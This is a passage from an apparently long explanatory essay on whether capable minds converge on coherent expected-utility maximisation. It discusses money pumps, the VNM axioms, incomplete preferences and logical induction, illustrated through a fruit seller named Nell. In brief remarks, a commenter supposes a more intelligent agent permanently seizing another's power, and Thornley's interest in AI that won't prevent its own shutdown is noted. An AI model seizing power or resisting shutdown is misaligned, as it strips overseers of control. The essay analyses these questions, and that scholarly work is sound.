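A commenter points out that this works only if coherence takes few resources. Compare an agent that never makes an incoherent step and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that makes an incoherent step 1% of the time and takes 0.99 units. If a single incoherent step loses the race, the faster agent wins only when it makes none. The probability of that is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which is 50.5% for 68 steps and just below half for 69. The faster agent is therefore more likely to win races of up to 68 steps, but not longer ones. The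 commenter notes that this arithmetic no longer applies once the coherent agent can exploit the other, but that a coherent agent has to evolve first.

By the same calculation, an agent that errs on 0.1% of its steps has an even chance of getting through about 692 steps without an error. To have an even chance on tasks ten times as long, it must err about a tenth as often per step. But if it continues after making errors, it will still average about 0.7 errors per task. Its error rate per step can therefore approach zero without reducing the average number of errors it makes on the longest tasks it has an even chance of completing without error.

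Selection also favors coherence only where it helps creatures survive or reproduce. Similarly, a trader who wastes all her evenings may do as well in the market as one who doesn't.

### Will methods that found coherence find more?

tsvibt argues for continued progress in another way. Very hard tasks require a lot of counting-up coherence, so a mind that can do them must have had methods for acquiring it. It would be a coincidence if those methods stopped working exactly when the mind became able to do the task that we happened to notice. More likely, they will go on producing coherence.

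This seems right as far as it goes. If a mind has been removing its flaws, we have no particular reason to think its progress is about to stop. But that doesn't tell us how fast it will improve or whether there is an ideal for it to reach. A method that adds 1 unit of coherence this year, half a unit next year and a quarter the year after, halving each time, will keep adding coherence forever, but the total will never pass 2. And even if the gains don't shrink, the opportunities the mind is missing may grow faster.

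tsvibt himself expects growth to bring more unity. He compares a young mind to an octopus, or at least to the octopus of popular science, whose tentacles mostly deal with their own surroundings and communicate only when they need to. As a mind learns, it draws analogies between activities, merges duplicate ideas and uses new understanding in more places. He also argues that the more counting-up coherence a mind has, the harder it is for an onlooker to point out its errors. As with the Arbital claim, how flawless the mind seems then depends partly on who is looking.

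Some of his other examples show that knowledge can stay in one part of a system for a very long time without reaching the rest. A child may know that a toy car is small enough to pick up with one hand and still try to climb into it. When the immune system finds an antibody that binds to a germ, the person doesn't become able to smell the germ. And nobody is born knowing what a spleen is, although the genome contains enough information to build one.

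### Good small changes and missed large ones

Removing flaws one by one is a search among small changes. Evolution also searches this way, and it never gave lions steel claws. Such a search can come close to the best result that small changes allow and still fall far short of what larger changes could achieve.

Suppose Nell has ten chores to do each morning and checks whether swapping any two would save time. If none of the 45 possible swaps helps, her routine has no flaw that a single swap could fix. But ten chores can be done in 3,628,800 orders, and she has compared hers with only 45 others.

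Some improvements also require several changes at once. Say that opening two hours earlier would lose Nell $10 a day because she'd have nothing fresh to sell, and buying from the night market would lose her $10 because the fruit would sit around until she opened. Doing both would earn her an extra $50. If she tries one change at a time and keeps only those that pay, she'll keep neither. A cleverer Nell might find this improvement by considering changes in pairs, but she could still miss those that require three changes at once.

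According to tsvibt, even a search of every possible computation, the widest that theorists describe, doesn't settle what an ideal mind would be, because the value of what a search finds depends on how the rest of the mind uses it. His example is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. He warns that it might give malignant outputs if a mind used it to make decisions.

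Sometimes there is no fixed best design, either. tsvibt notes that when a gene's advantage depends on how common the gene is, a population can keep shifting, and no genome is best at all times. Similarly, selling strawberries might be Nell's best plan until every other stall sells them too.

### When a company grows

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied the errors of AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and a dispute over their study soon turned to minds in general. In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one commenter, apparently kaarelh, argues that coherence, in one reasonable sense, plausibly doesn't increase with capability in typical cases. He probably agrees with people who say that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. The textbook reader and the infant described earlier come from the same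 comment, as does the example of taking up acrobatics without connecting it much to the rest of one's life.

These examples all concern relative coherence. Ten people in a room can know what everyone else is doing, and there are only so many ways to rearrange them. A company with tens of thousands of employees has two teams building the same thing, a third that would have wanted to know about it, and many other chances to do better with the people it already has.

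He also doubts, as in *An Advent of Thought*, that a mind's projects have to serve a common purpose. He is open to the possibility that minds eventually come to serve one grand purpose, but says he hasn't seen a good analysis that supports it. The online essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* goes further and claims that no human or other animal has the strong coherence of an expected utility maximiser, and that such coherence may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. The lack of examples is some evidence against rapid convergence, but weaker evidence about what much more capable minds would do, since nobody has observed any.

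One could reply that relative coherence isn't what matters, an objection kaarelh considers himself. He grants that a nematode worm might be more coherent than a human in his sense, but a young civilisation of orcas would much rather live next to the worm. Humans are dangerous to orcas because of something closer to absolute coherence, which plainly grows with capability. He suggests that people making this point should say so, or at least say which kind of coherence they mean.

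Someone replying to him distinguishes, much as Fogal and Risberg do, between parts that work against each other and parts that merely fail to help. Unlike the textbook reader, a person who keeps making a commitment she has a long record of abandoning is undermining herself. This distinction makes the evidence for the pessimistic side less worrying than it sounds, because a growing mind could have fewer parts that work against each other even while a growing share of its possible combinations goes unused.

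The same commenter suggests that a capable mind may be able to get by despite even harmful incoherence, by limiting the damage. If A is more intelligent but less coherent than B, A might still be able to permanently take away B's power, and nothing would then force A to become more coherent. The commenter says small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence, but that there's no clear evidence for this.

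Another participant in these debates has proposed defining general competence as intelligence times coherence. A mind with 10 units of intelligence and a coherence of 0.6 would then have a competence of 6, more than a perfectly coherent mind with 5 units. Competition would favour whichever of the two was easier to increase. It couldn't favour coherence alone for long, because raising coherence from 0.6 to its maximum of 1 would multiply competence by about 1.7, and any further gain would have to come from intelligence.

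Even a mind with open-ended goals, which has reason to work on its coherence early, would stop when fixing the next flaw would use more resources than it would gain. The mind might be very coherent by then, but it would become perfectly coherent only if the last flaws were as easy to fix as the first.

Another commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes a better objection to the idea that a mind can become more capable without becoming more coherent. The commenter argues that solving a new problem means breaking it down into problems one can already solve and combining the results through a long chain of reasoning. A system that loses track of its reasoning halfway can't do this, however much it knows. So the ability to solve new problems, which AI companies want, requires coherence over the length of the chain.

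I think this is correct for each task on its own, but it doesn't show that a mind's tasks must fit together. Google can finish a difficult engineering project while another of its projects makes the first one pointless.

### Knowing oneself and knowing the world

The participant who contrasted taking courses with going on long walks offers a reason why coherence and capability don't necessarily grow together. Coherence mainly requires a mind to know and change itself, while capability is mostly knowledge of the world. Any mind has limited computation compared with the world around it, so working on one leaves less time for the other. People who seek complete inner coherence can spend their whole lives on it, and some may achieve nothing else.

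Self-knowledge may also be unusually hard to get. Children learn many tangled habits from other people long before they can reflect on them. By the time they ask why they are the way they are, the answer lies in thousands of learned reactions that they can't inspect. The participant thinks the same is true of language models, which first learn from huge amounts of human text.

Someone else replies that coherence mostly means not undermining your own goals. A person can want many different things, including enough rest to avoid burning out, and still be coherent if she avoids actions that get her less of all of them. She doesn't need a complete theory of herself to do this. Nell can stop the circular trades by noticing that she's holding the same box of cherries again.

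Both seem right about different kinds of repair. Removing obvious waste often takes little effort and helps with almost everything, so I expect capable minds to do a lot of it. Finding out what all of one's habits are for, and making each useful to the others, takes much more effort. It also gets harder as a mind grows, because it has more to learn about itself.

### How fast do the parts fit together?

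A simple model, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, illustrates how much depends on this last point. A mind starts with 10 parts, which might be skills, concepts or habits. A mind with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this one starts with 45, all of which fit together. In each period it gains 10 parts and fits 100 more pairs together.

| Parts | Possible pairs | Pairs that fit | Share that fit |
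| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| 20 | 190 | 145 | 76% |
| 30 | 435 | 245 | 56% |
| 40 | 780 | 345 | 44% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 445 | 36% |

By the end the mind has almost ten times as many pairs that fit, but it also has 780 pairs that don't fit, where it used to have none. It has therefore moved further from both a rock and an ideal. At 100 parts, only 19% of the pairs would fit.

Now suppose that a bigger mind is also better at fitting its parts together. In each period it can fit 10 pairs for every part it now has. When it grows from 10 parts to 20, it gets 145 new pairs and can fit 200. When it grows from 40 to 50, it gets 445 and can fit 500. It can always fit all the new pairs, so the share of pairs that fit stays at 100%. If it could fit only 5 pairs per part, the share would fall and level off near 50%. That mind would keep growing and fitting more parts together forever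 without getting any closer to the ideal.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast integration scales, and none of the arguments for convergence includes a rate. The force Grace describes may or may not be strong enough to keep up, and tsvibt's methods could continue to work in any of these cases.

The model may overstate the difficulty for growing minds, because most pairs of parts don't need to fit. A company's canteen and its patent lawyers can ignore each other with little harm. If each part needs to fit with only nine others, every 10 new parts add just 45 pairs that matter, and a mind that can fit 100 pairs per period can easily keep up. On the other hand, some benefits come only from combining three parts, and 50 parts can form 19,600 groups of three.

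Omohundro's single scale is another way around this problem. Traders in a market with 50 goods don't have to work out 1,225 separate exchange rates, because 50 prices are enough to compare them all. A mind could similarly make its priorities consistent by connecting each part to one scale. This is a good reason to think that consistent trade-offs are easier to maintain as a mind grows than the table suggests. Knowledge is harder to share through a price. Everyone at Nell's stall can tell from the price of cherries how much a lost box matters, but her bookkeeper can't learn from it that the supplier who charged her twice is also the one whose boxes arrive half empty.

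## What does avoiding exploitation require of a mind's preferences?

Valuing everything on one scale would stop Nell's circular trades, but a less demanding change may be enough to keep her from being exploited. If so, wanting to stop losing money gives her no reason to become an expected utility maximiser.

Suppose the customer now charges Nell $1 for each swap, from cherries to apples to strawberries and back to cherries. A full round costs her $3, so if she starts with $100 in the till, after ten rounds she has her cherries and $70.

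The fee could be much smaller, but it must be above zero. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get it. Without this assumption, Nell could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything.

### Pumps against people who look ahead

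The pump works because Nell treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead she knows that the customer will make at most three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then work backwards from the third offer. If she held the strawberries, she'd pay to get the cherries back, so accepting the second offer would leave her with cherries and $97. Refusing it would leave her with apples and $99, and she prefers apples to cherries, so she'd refuse. She therefore accepts the first offer, because it gets her apples for $1 and she prefers that to keeping the cherries. She loses only the dollar she was willing to pay for the apples, even though her preferences are still circular.

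Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he has another, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. In Nell's case, the customer would announce that he'll first offer to go away for $1 and leave her with her cherries. If she refuses, he'll offer her strawberries for the cherries, with no fee. If she refuses that too, he'll offer apples for the cherries, again with no fee. He'll leave as soon as she accepts any offer.

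Nell knows she'd accept the apples, because she likes them more than cherries. That means refusing the strawberries would leave her with apples, which she likes less, so she'd accept the strawberries. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with strawberries. She likes cherries more than strawberries, by more than a dollar, so she pays. She could have kept the cherries for nothing by refusing all three offers.

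Some earlier money pumps against agents with foresight relied on the doubtful assumption that an agent would still trust her own rationality after acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this problem does not arise when the choice that backward reasoning recommends also ends the game, as paying the dollar does here. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 at the start.

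Nell could still escape by deciding in advance to refuse all three offers and sticking to that decision. Her tastes wouldn't change, so when the customer offered her the apples, she'd have to turn them down even though she likes them more than the cherries in her hand. Gustafsson rejects this escape because he assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, not on how she got there. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming agents have no memory, which rules out committing to a plan.

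Which side is right depends on the question. If we want to know whether circular preferences are irrational, it seems fair to complain that Nell can only protect herself by overruling them. Gustafsson is concerned with this question, and he doesn't assume that anyone is likely to meet the pumps he describes. To predict whether a capable mind will lose money, it's enough to know that it can keep to a plan.

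### Four axioms and a theorem

An agent can fall short of maximising expected utility without having circular preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what else it takes. In the usual modern version of their theorem, *X*, *Y* and *Z* are lotteries, including "lotteries" with only one possible prize. *X* ≽ *Y* means that the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means that it strictly prefers *X*. The lottery *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* gives *X* with probability *p* and otherwise gives *Z*. There are four axioms:

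- Completeness: for all *X* and *Y*, either *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*. The agent can compare any two options, even if it finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- Independence: if *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* whenever 0 < *p* < 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z*. The agent will risk the worst option for the best one if the odds are good enough, but not if they're bad enough.

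The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, so that *X* ≽ *Y* exactly when the expected utility of *X* is at least as high as that of *Y*. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose Nell revises her preferences to satisfy the axioms, and we set strawberries at 10 and cherries at 2. We then find the lottery between strawberries and cherries that she considers exactly as good as apples. Apples get that lottery's expected utility, which is 6 if the chance of strawberries is 50% and 8 if it is 75%.

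This theorem identifies the agents that a utility function can represent. It involves no trades or losses, and it leaves open what happens to other agents. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that writers on AI safety have overlooked this for about fifteen years. They often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated option, meaning one that is worse for it than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Some concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem does cover dominated choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

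Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and he offered a small coherence theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that has a price for every switch from one situation to another, with a negative price if it would need compensation. The theorem assumes that nobody can lead the agent back to where it started while making it pay overall. If the agent would pay to switch from A to B and from B to C, it must then demand money to switch from C back to A, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepts the proof but says it only rules out cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every switch can compare everything. Shah and Thornley agree about most of the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone made a serious mistake.

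To show that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, you need a separate money pump for each axiom. The one for independence is fairly simple. Suppose Nell likes apples more than cherries, but would rather have a ticket that wins cherries on heads than a ticket that wins apples on heads. She has the apple ticket and pays $1 to swap it for the cherry ticket. If the coin lands tails, she has lost $1. If it lands heads, she pays another $1 to swap her cherries for apples and has lost $2. Either way, she would have been better off keeping her original ticket. This version works only against someone who doesn't look ahead, but Gustafsson thinks he has a compelling argument for independence too.

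It is harder than it looks to show that avoiding exploitation requires transitive preferences. As Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the classic money pump works only on cycles of strict preference, and preferences can be intransitive in other ways. Suppose Nell finds apples exactly as good as pears, and pears exactly as good as plums, but prefers apples to plums. A customer could offer her a cent to swap apples for pears, another cent to swap pears for plums, and then charge her a dollar to return to apples. If she takes each offer as it comes, she loses 98 cents. But this works only if a cent is enough to make her prefer each of the first two swaps, and it may not be if she can't compare apples with pears at all.

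An agent without complete preferences has no utility function, and Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

### When neither option is better

Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though any agent offered two things has to do something. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. The first is indifference. You don't mind which of two pots of $10 you get, and adding a dollar to one settles the matter. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. You may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help you decide. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

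Philosophers have long used small improvements like the extra dollar to argue that preferences can be incomplete. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) analyses several of these arguments and concludes that they needn't reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

Preferences with gaps do seem open to a money pump, though. Suppose Nell prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but can't rank the album against either. She starts with the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she has nothing against the swap. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

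However, her preferences don't require her to accept either offer. She might just as well keep the album, and then the dealer has made an ordinary swap he may not have wanted. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing and agrees that it would be a poor way to make money.

Thornley blocks it altogether with the rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Nell turned down A-plus to get the album, so she won't now accept A. She keeps the album, which doesn't go against any of her preferences because she never preferred A to the album.

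Thornley shows that the rule can't make her act against a preference in any other case if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because she likes it less than X, so she has to take Z. That would go against her preferences only if she liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also like Z less than X, so both options would be worse than X. Since she knew which offers were coming, she wouldn't have turned X down.

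Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. A-plus is gone by the time Nell chooses between A and the album, so he thinks it shouldn't affect her choice. If she goes wrong by ending up with A, her mistake must have been giving up A-plus, since that swap could lead to something she likes less and couldn't lead to anything she likes more. He also thinks that what is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so he concludes that she should refuse the first swap even if she would have kept the album. He then constructs a more elaborate pump that forces agents who are cautious in this way to lose.

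The comparison with sunk costs isn't convincing. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket gives up an evening she'd have enjoyed more. Nell gives up nothing by her present standards when she keeps the album, since she has to break the tie somehow and her past choices are as good a guide as a coin. It's also strange to require her to avoid the second choice when she has complete control over it. Circular preferences differ from gaps here, because with them she has to refuse something she currently likes more to stick to her plan.

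A more troubling objection is that following Thornley's rule may itself fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences. If Nell will never again swap the album for the egg, it's hard to see how that differs from preferring the album. Thornley concedes that following such a rule moves an agent's preferences towards completeness. But he says they'd become complete only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

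Petersen (2023) studies a formal version of the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never drifts into a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. If Nell might drift from A-plus to A, she is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may pick any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless that plan was strictly worse at an earlier point than another plan that is acceptable now.

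Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule meet both standards even though their preferences have gaps. This holds whether they plan afresh at each step, reason backwards from the end, or stick to an initial plan. The result also covers uncertainty, although for agents who plan afresh the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Their preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

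There are also limits to how far the rule can fill in gaps. Suppose Nell chose the album over A-plus, expecting no further offers, and a dealer then unexpectedly offers her A. The rule makes her refuse, so she now acts as if she ranked the album above the egg. But suppose the egg and the album can each come with anything from $0 to $9, and she can compare two eggs or two albums but never an egg with an album. However many surprising offers she gets, the rule will always leave her free to choose between at least two options, the egg with $9 and the album with $9. In general, there is at least one such option in each group of things she can compare, provided that comparability and preference are transitive and chance events play no part. If the surprises only reveal new routes to options she already knew about, the rule doesn't fill in any gaps.

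### Would it pay to fill in the gaps?

An agent might avoid every pump and still do better with complete preferences. Wentworth once argued that agents with gaps in their preferences aren't necessarily making a mistake, citing financial markets as an example. Another researcher changed his mind with an argument that Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out in *Why Not Subagents?* They picture such an agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. The first two columns of scores are theirs, and the last adds them up.

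| Topping | John | David | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. Before any offers come in, they could sign a contract to give up these vetoes. Together they'd then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

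The contract could leave one of them worse off if one kind of swap came up more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell add a lottery. Suppose John's concession would turn 20 mushroom evenings in every 100 into anchovy evenings, and David's would then turn 30 anchovy evenings into pepperoni evenings. They agree that John's concession will definitely apply and David's will apply with probability two-thirds. On average they eat as much anchovy as before, but 20 evenings move from mushroom to pepperoni, so John and David each gain 20 points.

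Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers one thing to another and can't rank a third against either. Such preferences are unstable, because the agent has a reason to change them until a utility function fits them. Wentworth and Lorell call their argument a sketch. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they swap pizzas, which is oddly short-sighted.

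Thornley's reply focuses on the short-sightedness. If John and David can foresee that they'll be able to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they can agree to both swaps at once without a contract. He proposes that an agent should rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member of the committee and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. If John and David can't foresee the second swap, they'll never learn what they missed, so missing it gives them no reason to change. A designer who knows more than the agent might have a reason to change it, but that is a different argument.

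Wentworth answers that real agents often look ahead without knowing which trades they'll be offered. Thornley extends the rule to cover this. Suppose there's a 50% chance that someone will offer John and David pepperoni for their anchovy. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is then a gamble. If they prefer the gamble to the mushroom pizza, they take it, and if they can't rank the two, neither choice is a mistake.

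He also shows that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences doesn't always help it. Suppose the agent can't rank A against B. Half the time, choosing A makes it miss a chance at an improved A, and the other half, choosing B makes it miss a chance at an improved B. If it chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is always 0.5, so a firm preference for A or B doesn't help. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B lowers the chance of a mistake to 40%, but foresight would lower it to zero.

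Still, Wentworth and Lorell make an important point. Their contract ranks the options in the same order as the total scores in the table. More generally, if John and David can use lotteries, any overall plan that captures all their joint gains will maximise some weighted total of their two scores. A committee will therefore act like a single expected utility maximiser for as long as it follows such a plan.

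Wentworth makes a similar complaint about Petersen's result. He thinks the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so all the gaps get filled at once. Petersen replies that a single choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent that can choose from A, A-plus and B might take B today and A-plus next time. Petersen had already made a similar point in his essay, using a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily.

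Both are partly right. Each plan fits some scale, but the agent can use a different scale every time it makes a new plan. This matters a lot for the claim that growing minds settle on one fixed utility function, though hardly at all for whether the agent wastes anything, because avoiding waste doesn't determine which scale a mind will use or make it use the same one again. Thornley cares about the difference because he hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that won't go out of their way to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

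### Which outcomes count?

Everything so far has assumed that we know what Nell is choosing between. Shah's twitching creature shows why this assumption matters. If we can assign utilities to whole histories, we can rank the one in which Nell went round the circle ten times and lost $30 above all others, and by that ranking she chose perfectly.

Gustafsson faces a version of this problem. A defender of circular preferences could say that "cherries minus a dollar" is a different outcome from "cherries minus a dollar when I could have kept the dollar", and that Nell likes the first but avoids the second. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. That seems sensible, but it means we can't use a money pump to show that someone is irrational until we've decided what it's rational to care about.

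Another approach is to restrict what the agent values to the final outcome. The online essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, each time using one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Only the last number earns points. To play well, the player can record the best score reachable from each number at each turn. If the score is the final number itself, the entry for 97 with one turn left is 99, because the player can add 2.

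For these notes to be consistent, the value of each number must equal the highest value among the numbers the player can reach from it on the next turn. This rule holds whichever final numbers earn points, so if the notes break it anywhere, an observer can tell they are wrong without knowing what the player wants.

The same method works on behaviour alone. Suppose a system always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If it's trying to get the best final outcome, the carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, which is only possible if all three are worth the same. If a system's choices go in circles among enough of its options, the only scale that fits its behaviour gives every option the same value.

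This answers Shah, but it adds an assumption about what the agent cares about. One commenter on the essay gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to act with honour along the way. Another notes that the test depends on the agent's environment. If the agent can never return to an earlier situation, and only one route leads to each situation, every way of behaving passes. Shah doesn't think coherence arguments can show that an AI system will pursue goals, though he thinks there are other, plausible arguments that it will.

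### From avoiding pumps to predicting minds

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, assesses the case for expecting AI systems at least as capable as humans to act like expected utility maximisers. Its two main premises are that breaking any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable, and that such systems won't be exploitable. The argument for the second premise is that developers will probably work hard to make their systems competent, and an exploitable system is less competent. Grace describes a similar incentive to reform, but here the developers do the reforming.

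Bales rejects the first premise because of continuity. Suppose Nell would pay a penny to avoid any risk of going blind, whether it's 10% or one in a billion. This breaks the continuity axiom, but nobody can use it to guarantee that she loses, because each time she pays she gets slightly better odds of something she cares about enormously. Bales also doubts that advanced systems would necessarily avoid this behaviour. On completeness, he leans the other way from Thornley and suspects that the pump succeeds when the aim is only to model how a system behaves, though he doesn't argue for this at length.

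If we knew that a mind was unexploitable, we would know a lot about its preferences, because very few possible patterns of preference contain no circles. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one topping in each of the ten pairs that the five pizza toppings can form. There are 1,024 possible patterns of preference, and only 120 of them contain no circles. With ten toppings, only about one pattern in 9.7 million contains none. A mind whose preferences contain no circles therefore probably didn't get that way by accident.

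But all 120 rankings of the five toppings are equally safe from pumps, including the ones that put cheese first. If the agent can also have gaps in its preferences and follows a rule like Thornley's, 4,231 patterns are safe. We can know that an agent has one of these patterns without knowing which topping it wants or whether it can bake. Bales likewise suggests that asking what goals, if any, an AI system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than looking for the right formal model of how it makes decisions.

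## Can a mind with limited computing power become unexploitable?

Nell's beliefs can cost her money as reliably as her preferences can. Suppose she treats her confidence in a claim as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell at that price. She is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and, without noticing the conflict, also 60% confident that it will stay dry. A customer sells her a ticket on each for 60 cents, so she has spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever the weather. Decision theorists call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If her two prices had added up to 80 cents, the customer could have bought both tickets from her and made 20 cents, so she is safe only if they add up to exactly $1.

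### Not knowing what follows from what you know

Nell can fix her weather prices as soon as someone points out the problem, but her accounts are harder. She has a list of 400 sales and is 50% confident that they add up to more than $3,000. The list already determines the total, so anyone who has added it up can bet against her without risk.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about a coin toss. Nell can work out the total just by thinking, but she can't work out how a hidden coin has landed that way. Probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty that thought alone could resolve. The paper's example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so by the laws of probability everyone should be at least as confident of it as they are that 1 + 1 =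 2. If it is false, everyone should give it a probability of zero. Someone who gives it 10%, which seems sensible, is open to a Dutch book from anyone who has worked out the digit.

So a mind would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs to be safe from every Dutch book. A faster computer would help with the 87,653rd digit, but some digits and sums would always be beyond its reach. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, notes that obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so we can't expect a mind's estimates to obey them before it has done that computation.

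### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a weaker possibility, that a mind with limited computing power might be safe from every opponent whose computing power is also limited. They make this precise by treating the mind's beliefs as prices in a market.

Every day, the mind posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical claim, and it has to buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes more and more theorems. By day *n*, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

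A trader is a rule that turns the date and the price history into orders to buy and sell. The rule has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* can't grow faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. Its orders also have to change without sudden jumps as prices change.

A trader may hold most of its shares in claims that nobody has settled yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every way that the theorems published so far allow. A trader exploits the mind if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A mind is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

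Suppose the mind always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day, each worth $1 if the claim is proved. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5. On day 1,000 it holds shares that cost $500 and are worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. If it's provable that A or B is true, but neither is provable separately, then a share in A at 20 cents and a share in B at 30 cents cost 50 cents together and are worth at least $1.

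The definition of exploitation is lenient to the mind in two ways. A gambler who wins by risking ever larger amounts doesn't count as exploiting it, because the gambler's possible losses have no limit. A trader that takes a million dollars and then makes nothing more doesn't count either, because its winnings stop growing.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

A program can satisfy this definition even though there are infinitely many traders. A single trader is easy to deal with. Suppose it buys 10 × (0.60 − *p*) shares in a claim when the price is *p* dollars, and sells when that number is negative. At 60 cents it doesn't trade, so it can't win anything. Because a trader's orders change gradually with the price, there is always a price at which it can't profit, either because it doesn't trade or because it is buying at $1 or selling at $0. The same is true when a trader deals in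 many claims at once and each price affects all its orders, though proving this takes Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third and so on, which is less than $1 in total.

Now a second trader enters, buying 5 × (0.30 − *p*) shares. At 50 cents, the first trader buys one share and the second sells one. One of them will lose money, but the mind loses nothing because it only matched their orders.

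To deal with every efficient trader, the program works through a list of them, adding one to a pool each day. It gives each trader a budget and scales down the orders of those further down the list. If any trader could make unlimited gains, so could the pool, because the others can lose no more than $2 in total. But the program treats the pool as a single trader and sets prices so that it never gains as much as $1.

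The proof also implies a limit on each trader's winnings. The pool includes a copy of the *k*-th trader with a budget of *b* dollars, scaled down by a factor of 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. That copy can't gain more than $3, so the full-size trader can't gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a $1 budget, the tenth trader can take at most $6,144, which is bearable, but the limit for the hundredth trader with the same budget is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

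### Claims that prove true half the time

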